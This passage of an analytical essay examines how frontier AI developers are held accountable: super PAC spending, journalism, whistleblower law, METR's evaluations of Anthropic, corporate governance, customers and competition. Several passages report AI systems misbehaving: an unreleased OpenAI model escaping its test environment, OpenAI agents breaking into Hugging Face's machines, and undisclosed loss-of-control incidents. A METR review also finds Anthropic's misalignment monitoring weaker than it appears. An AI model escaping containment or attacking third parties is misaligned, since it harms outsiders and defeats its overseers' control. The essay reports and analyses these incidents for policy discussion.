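Developers and their investors also took part in the election, mostly through super PACs, campaign funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Gage, using the news site Transformer's tracker, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups calling for stronger safeguards spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million.

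| Groups | Main donors | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won mainly in safe seats |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and researchers at Anthropic, among others | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
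| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making money from the AI industry a liability for candidates | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

Gage warns against reading much into the apparent success of the last two groups, because most of their targets were Republicans in a year when that party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. Public First's results are more informative because it supported candidates of both parties who favoured safeguards. The Democrats won, while most of the Republicans lost. The districts differed in other ways, but this pattern suggests that party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI or the money behind it.

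Among competitive general election races, Leading the Future spent the most backing Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), but finished with more than $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of the money had gone into primaries, where parties choose their candidates and fewer people vote.

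The race that drew the most spending was a congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, won a congressional seat in San Francisco with Public First's support.

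### Whether the money turns accountability around

Officials are supposed to answer to voters for how strictly the state treats developers, but a developer's backers can make officials worry about them instead. The backers can ask where a candidate stands, judge the answer, and spend millions supporting or opposing the candidate. By Bovens's definition this is probably control rather than accountability, because no official has a duty to explain anything to a super PAC. But it may have the same effect as accountability if legislators learn that a bill on frontier models will bring an expensive campaign against them.

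The cryptocurrency industry developed this method. Its super PAC Fairshake raised a very large fund, attacked candidates who favoured strict rules and supported friendly ones in both parties. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White 2026) describes how such groups also give fairly small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the group's record. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. White thinks much of the groups' leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them.

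Defenders reply that this spending is ordinary politics. Trade unions, churches and environmental groups all spend money to elect people who agree with them, and since 2010 the Supreme Court has protected independent spending by companies as free speech. Voters still decide, and in 2026 they heard from both sides and mostly rejected the candidates on whom the industry had spent heavily in close races. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Anthropic is also hard to accuse of escaping accountability, because it asks for rules on itself. Explaining its first donation to Public First Action, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made policy, and cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

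This reply is convincing about the right to spend but much less so about legislators' fear. Super PACs' win rates don't measure how many legislators decided against sponsoring a bill, and a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. White and Hashim both expect legislators to be less afraid after November, which assumes that they were afraid before. The comparison with unions is also imperfect, because a union spends on behalf of many members, whereas three donations of $25 million provided most of Leading the Future's money.

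Money for safeguards raises the same question, because part of it comes from a developer. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. The rules Anthropic favours would bind it too, but a company with a large safety programme may find them cheaper to follow than a rival would. The press at first described the money as support for candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* then reported Anthropic's statement that it had forbidden the nonprofit to use the first donation to influence federal elections, and Anthropic (2026) extended the restriction to the second donation and to state and local elections. The restriction is real, but a nonprofit that can pay for public education with Anthropic's donation has more of its other donors' money left for campaigns.

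### From public demand to a law

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and any system with at least one of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the definitions are broad enough to cover systems already in use.

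The bill shows that a demand for a halt can get as far as Congress. The demand does not come only from the left. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how the backlash against AI has made unlikely allies of Sanders and Bannon, Trump's former strategist. But the bill has not become law, and it lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress.

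Other Democrats treat the election as a mandate for less drastic rules. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Representative Lori Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI safeguards and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. She had already proposed a frontier AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Hashim expects a stronger bill, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass early in 2027, and thinks the defeat may make President Trump more willing to sign it.

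That forecast may be too optimistic. Irwin and colleagues point out that the Democrats who won are a varied group with little consensus on AI. The votes offer limited guidance, because people can oppose a data centre without asking for tests of frontier models. Irwin and colleagues also expect voters in 2028 to judge Democrats by whether AI policy has changed their daily lives. People notice a lower electricity bill much sooner than a safety test, so legislators who want credit by then have a reason to address data centres before models.

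## Journalists, campaign groups, whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Few voters will ever read a safety test, so they learn about one from somebody who has, such as a reporter, a campaigner, an employee who speaks out, or an evaluator whom the company let in. All of them belong to diagonal accountability, which the V-Dem researchers rated strong on information and weak on sanctions.

Anybody may investigate a company without authorisation from a statute or a majority vote, so a developer that refuses to talk to one reporter may find that another has already called its former staff. But because everybody has this freedom, it carries no authority over the company. A journalist who could fine OpenAI would be an official, and courts would have to restrain them like any other official.

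Publicity can still hurt a developer by damaging its reputation among people whose goodwill it needs, or by bringing facts to a forum that can punish it.

Reputational pressure sometimes works without a court or regulator, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* reported that these agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. Within about a week Sam Altman had apologised and OpenAI had released former staff from the clause. But OpenAI gave up little by conceding, and the people it had offended were the ones it hoped to recruit.

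Grades seem to have less effect. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has reviewers grade AI companies on safety, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral objected that the method penalised companies that publish their models' weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but the ranking doesn't show whether its earlier grade contributed. Over the two years to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses, which the reviewers marked as a growing harm. Since none of the four kept its ban, bad grades may have little influence when defence contracts are at stake.

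### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, is a classic description of the route through a stronger forum. Scholars had complained that the US Congress neglected its duty to watch the federal agencies, because it held few inspections. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking for only one kind of oversight, which they called police-patrol oversight. In this kind, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions to find violations and discourage others. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

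McCubbins and Schwartz argued that sensible politicians prefer fire alarms to police patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on harmless conduct and may miss harmful conduct. With an alarm, the people who were hurt do most of the searching at their own expense, and the legislator gets the credit for stepping in.

The argument assumes that people who are harmed will notice. A farmer who loses a subsidy will, but the assumption is much less safe for AI, where the most important decisions may concern a model nobody outside the laboratory has used. By California's count, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its loss-of-control incidents, so no outsider could raise an alarm about those. An alarm system for frontier developers therefore needs insiders. A patrol needs staff who understand the models, and the European AI Office, which has the strongest legal right to patrol, has too few of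 them.

### What happens after people learn something

The best evidence that publicity disciplines politicians comes from a quirk of American geography. James Snyder and David Strömberg, in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), wanted to know whether members of Congress work harder when local newspapers write about them. A simple comparison would mislead, because hard-working members may attract reporters. So Snyder and Strömberg used the fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts, which they call congruence. For a county in a given district,

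congruence = Σ (paper's share of sales in the county × share of that paper's readers who live in the district),

where the sum runs over all the papers sold in the county. Suppose one paper has 60% of the county's sales and 80% of its readers in the district, while the other has 40% of sales and 10% of its readers there. Congruence is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. A paper whose readers mostly live in one district has a good reason to cover that district's representative. When states redraw their district boundaries, congruence changes for reasons that have little to do with how diligent anybody is.

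Where newspaper markets matched congressional districts poorly, papers ran fewer stories about the local representative, and voters were less able to name, describe or rate them. Representatives with less coverage testified less often at congressional hearings and voted with their party more often. Their areas also received less federal money. The study is persuasive because it finds an effect at each step, from coverage to voters' knowledge to representatives' conduct to federal spending.

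It also suggests a difficulty for AI, because the effect depended on readers and voters being largely the same people. National and foreign outlets write most of the news about frontier developers, but Rob Bonta, the official with the most active case against OpenAI, answers to Californians, who are about one American in nine. Readers elsewhere cannot use a vote to influence whether he pursues the attack on Hugging Face.

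Citizens can also monitor a service provider directly, though two experiments in Uganda that tested this had different results. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural clinics in nine districts. At 25 of them, chosen at random, local organisations gave villagers a report card on the clinic's performance, met with villagers and with staff, then brought the two groups together to agree on improvements and how villagers would check them. A year later, the treated clinics saw about 20% more outpatients, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison areas.

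Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson modelled a much larger trial closely on that one. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019) covers 376 health centres in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households. Treatment quality and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but clinic use and child mortality did not change. The researchers found no evidence that the gains came from villagers putting pressure on staff.

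The later result deserves more weight because a few unusual places can produce a large average among 25 treated clinics, which is much less likely with 376 centres. But both results may be accurate for their time. Child mortality in Uganda fell steeply between the trials, so the second programme had fewer easy gains to make.

Neither programme gave villagers any power over a nurse's job or pay. Jonathan Fox thinks this kind of gap explains many disappointing results. For *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?* (2015), Fox reread 25 quantitative evaluations and found that they had tested two different types of programme under one name. Tactical programmes provide information in one locality, on the assumption that citizens will act on it with enough force to change what officials do. Strategic programmes combine several methods, make it safer for people to organise, and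 strengthen the state's capacity to respond, a combination Fox describes as voice and "teeth". Results were mixed for tactical programmes and more promising for strategic ones, although strategic programmes are harder to test because they change many things at once.

Fox's distinction lets readers judge a campaign against a developer by identifying the body with enforcement power and checking what it did.

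### The campaign over OpenAI's charity

In this case the body to appeal to was easy to identify. Public Citizen wrote to Bonta in January 2024 to ask whether OpenAI still deserved its charitable status. After OpenAI announced its restructuring plan that December, more than 50 organisations, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. The same month, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that the charity's assets included control over the technology, and that money could not make up for losing that control.

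On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that this followed "hearing from civic leaders" and talks with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general were the forum here, and in October they secured the conditions on the company's restructuring.

It is harder to say how much of this the campaigners caused. Both attorneys general had a legal duty to review the plan anyway, Elon Musk was suing to stop it, and OpenAI was in a hurry to settle. The coalition had few secrets to reveal, since OpenAI's founding documents were public. It contributed a legal argument, a long list of respectable names, and some assurance to the attorneys general, both elected, that people would notice if they let the matter drop. It did not get everything it wanted. Several groups had asked for the charity's wealth to go to a nonprofit fully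 independent of the company, but the settlement left most of the same people on the boards of both the charity and the company.

The campaign also put a burden on its members. In 2025, as part of its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several groups that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, and asked about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind them. OpenAI can easily afford to issue subpoenas, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer to respond. Some groups will take that into account before they sign another petition.

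### A thousand signatures against Anthropic

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They could sign comfortably because the statement named no company and included no request for an explanation from anyone.

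The statement the Center organised on 18 November 2026 does name one. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and some accelerationists, who want AI developed faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

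Such a mixed list is unusual, and it makes the statement hard for Anthropic to dismiss as the work of one faction. It also makes the demand less clear, because a safety researcher who thinks Anthropic is moving too fast and an accelerationist who dislikes its lobbying for regulation can agree on the same statement while wanting the company to do opposite things.

Because the statement came shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, the forums most likely to matter are investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. The SEC judges whether a company has told investors the truth about its product, not whether the product is safe. The signatories would have to show that Anthropic had misled investors, which is harder because the February decision was public. By early December neither the SEC nor any large investor had publicly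 acted on the statement. Without a forum whose job covers the complaint, a statement with a thousand signatures has about the same effect as good press coverage.

### Protection for insiders

Employees can report what outsiders cannot see, but they risk losing their jobs and sometimes being sued. California's SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's other rules. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal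 reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to their directors at least quarterly.

The term "covered employee" is narrow, including only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to find a concealed test result may fall outside it, and so may a contractor. California's older labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency, but much of what worries people at AI laboratories does not break any law.

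The EU's protection is broader. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the authority that receives a report generally has to give feedback within three months. A person may go straight to the press and stay protected under some conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But most of the people who train frontier models work in California, and a European court would struggle to help a researcher dismissed by an employer in San Francisco.

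In both systems the forum is clear, since the attorney general can sue and the Commission can fine. It is not publicly known whether either has done so because of an insider's report. By early December 2026, no case under SB 53 or the AI Act had openly relied on one, but this tells us little because a working anonymous channel leaves few traces. From 2027 the attorney general's office must publish an annual summary of such reports, which should give the first count.

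Insiders used other routes before these existed. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators, which federal rules forbid. No penalty has become public. Unlike SB 53, the SEC's whistleblower program offers a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. A researcher at a frontier laboratory may give up shares worth far more than that, but the reward offsets some of the risk.

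Others resign and say why. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His complaint was about where the industry is heading, whereas SB 53 was written for complaints about a specific danger at a particular company. The warning reached readers, but no official had a duty to answer it.

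### METR inside Anthropic

Of the outsiders that have published on a frontier developer's internal evidence, none has seen more of it than METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do. In 2026 it reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The early reviews consisted largely of close reading. For a review of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted copy of its report, which Anthropic revised between February and March. In May METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of the same model automating research and development. METR agreed about the risk but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. That evidence came partly from a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had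 counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR that the model was not capable enough to automate this work. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too.

In October the subject was misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were still limited, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the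 company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The November assessment involved much more access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no money but accepted free tokens, the units in which Anthropic sells the use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that the company could turn down individual requests.

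METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

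Readers cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up its competitors. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

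The access still revealed something no outsider could have found. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's best estimate was just under two and it said it might plausibly be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

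Five days later Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. This differs slightly from what METR had suggested, but the filing may still be a response to METR. It is the closest the assessment has come to having a visible effect inside the company.

### Whether an invited evaluator is a forum

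Dario Amodei has compared evaluators with employee-like access to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges objects that METR has about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands and that its free tokens are worth a great deal of money. METR also shares a building with staff from AI laboratories and has received money that came originally from investors in Anthropic. Gyges considers this lack of independence the most serious problem. The last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a company cannot opt out of real regulation.

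The doubts about independence are fair, and some come from METR's own disclosures. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. But Gyges wrote in mid-September, before the October and November reviews, which are hard to read as the work of people protecting their friends. METR told the public that Anthropic had understated its acceleration and that its case on misalignment fell well short.

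Most elements of Bovens's test are present. Anthropic has taken on an obligation, its staff explained their work, METR asked questions, and by Brinsa's account METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. But METR still cannot impose a consequence that does not depend on Anthropic's tolerance. It can publish, which is an informal sanction, but Anthropic decides how much of the evidence is published. METR itself acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

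Since October the arrangement has become more regular. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced continuing access for METR and set conditions of independence, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees now have desks, equipment and internal tools, although Anthropic can still insist on some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This access gives METR better information but no more power to sanction Anthropic. Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators. In September it declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

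METR seems more like an expert witness than a forum. A witness can give honest, well-informed and damaging evidence, but still needs a court to act on it. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which has more power, though it presumably cannot pass on what it learned under Anthropic's terms. The AI Office would not need it to, since it can demand documents directly from Anthropic.

One body, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science, tried to act on the November assessment. It had already invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on AI security (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). The listed questions included whether companies should decide for themselves when a model needs independent testing. On 27 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Pip White, Anthropic's head for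 the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess.

Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), saying that if Anthropic was worried about rivals reading the material, it could give the committee a copy in confidence. Byrne asked for one by 11 December. The request is a good test of the company's stated reason because a parliamentary committee is not a rival developer.

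Byrne may not be able to insist. Commons committees can order people to produce papers, but the House last fined anyone in 1666 and usually just reprimands people who refuse. The power works best on people who are in the country. In 2018 another committee wanted internal Facebook documents and learned that an American businessman who held copies was visiting London. Parliament sent an officer to his hotel, and the committee got the papers.

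## Investors, customers, employees and rival developers

In August 2026, three months before California sued it, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. No court or regulator had ordered the pause. The people who can press a developer that quickly are mostly those it needs to stay in business, such as investors, customers and staff. Rivals influence a developer differently, because each sets its pace partly by watching the others.

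The three directional types leave these parties out because they are neither voters nor state bodies, and most do not work by informing others. Grant and Keohane's mechanisms include them, mainly as market and peer accountability. Investors, customers and staff are linked directly to the developer by their money, business or labour. But the public has not authorised any of them to act for it, so they may penalise a developer only for harming their own interests.

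### Owners and boards

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who can question and dismiss the chief executive. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, but shareholders generally choose directors to look after their investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body the power to choose most or all of the directors.

The safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release under conditions that state attorneys general obtained in 2025. The Foundation also held about 26% of the company after its restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Halting a profitable model could therefore shrink the Foundation's own funds.

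OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, before the restructuring, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it depended on staff and investors to keep the company running. It had also explained its reasons poorly, which made it hard for anyone to take its side.

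Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and an arrangement designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money by slowing it down. The trustees hold special shares that let them elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

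The founders also have a great deal of power. A single share held by their joint company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so members of the public who buy ordinary shares cannot outvote them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that, as a "failsafe" for investors, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the majority required was to rise over time.

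This rule is the main reason to doubt the Trust's power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the doubt before the share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees, who would run the company only once enough founders had left. "Powerless" still seems too strong, because the trustees can replace directors without anyone's approval, and overruling them would be public and embarrassing. But if the Trust ever had to discipline the founders, they would hold the most votes for overruling it.

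OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' profits, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a large listed company they need at least $2 million of shares. Someone who is harmed by Claude but owns no stock cannot bring such a suit, even though the directors are supposed to consider that person's interests.

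### What Anthropic must now disclose

The filing made public several things that a private company can keep to itself, including $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish quarterly accounts, have an outside firm audit its accounts every year, and report certain events within four business days.

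Beyond these fixed items, Anthropic has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. If one of its agents copied a stranger's data, it would have to tell investors when costly lawsuits were likely, but might not have to otherwise. The rule on prompt reporting of cybersecurity incidents concerns break-ins to a company's own systems, so it would probably not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

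The duty still matters for safety, because investors can sue over a misleading statement. In an amended version of this filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its acceleration threshold. Lawyers check such a document far more closely than a blog post, but they may also prefer to make a danger sound ordinary. Mowshowitz complains that the original filing barely mentions the risk of extinction and downplays what the company would sacrifice for safety. If investors sued successfully after an accident, the damages would go to shareholders who had lost money, not to the accident's victims.

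Investors do not seem to have minded a signed statement accusing Anthropic of being "not a safe AI company". Two days after its publication, Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91, about 7% above their offer price of $83 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The price might have been higher without the statement, but the company still expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale.

Some of the buyers of Anthropic's stock had their own reasons to want the company to grow. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment and has offered to help finance the bill, bought about $1 billion of stock. Google, a rival developer that also finances Anthropic, put in about $10 billion. A supplier that earns more when Anthropic uses more computing power is unlikely to push the company to slow down.

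### Customers

Customers can leave a developer faster than regulators can act, and they sometimes leave on other people's behalf. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Within days, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans.

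The attack on Hugging Face had no comparable effect. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September, about two months after the attack, because demand for its new Astra model was using up its computing power. The people who had uninstalled ChatGPT in February could imagine being under surveillance themselves, but few users had any connection with the machines that OpenAI's agents broke into.

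Anthropic's customers seem to have cared mostly about the product. Its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', and mentions concerns about data retention with one model. These are good reasons for customers to switch, but they concern harm to the customers themselves.

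A government is an unusual customer because voters can hold it to account for what it buys. If it bought only from audited developers, it would be using its buying power to benefit people who never use the product. The Defense Department did something close to the opposite when it cut off Anthropic for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows that a large customer can also penalise a developer for protecting outsiders.

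### Employees

Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so a threat to resign gives those researchers influence. In 2018 some 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. They were acting to protect people outside the company. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the employees had no means of enforcing the weapons ban, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

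Employees also have interests of their own. OpenAI's staff were expecting to sell shares at a high price when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, though many may have thought the board was wrong. Either way, they used their power against the body that oversaw the company. At Anthropic, employees' votes could help override the Trust.

In July 2026 employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It received 1,171 signatures. It was an unusual protest because Dario Amodei signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories made no threats and asked nothing of their employers, so the letter is better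 evidence of what staff believe than of any power they have used.

### Whether competition protects the public

The best argument for relying on market pressure is that it makes harming outsiders expensive for the company responsible. A developer whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits and anxious staff, and may lose customers to a rival with a better record. If the rival gains by being visibly safer, others have a reason to copy it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Competition also spreads power, so safety doesn't depend on a single company staying careful. Altman and Brockman emphasise the benefit of spreading power in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

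The argument depends on customers and staff being able to tell which developer is safer. They could not have known about most of the loss-of-control incidents that California says OpenAI kept private. Competition also makes such information scarcer. METR had to leave out most of its best evidence about Anthropic to avoid helping rival developers.

The opposing argument is that a developer that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone, including its rivals. Customers notice a better model at once but cannot notice an accident that a delay prevented. Anthropic's leases of $417 billion equal about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so it cannot easily afford a long pause. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, admit in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the incentives of commercial and national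 competition "are hard to escape".

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold models back until safeguards were adequate and adopted a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a later version of this argument, in which Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

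Critics, including the organisers of the November statement, thought Anthropic was abandoning its main promise just as it began to matter. Rivals were always likely to be less careful, so a promise that lapses for that reason gave little protection. The change was also Anthropic's own decision. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its reasons when it materially changes its safety framework, but does not penalise the developer for weakening the framework.

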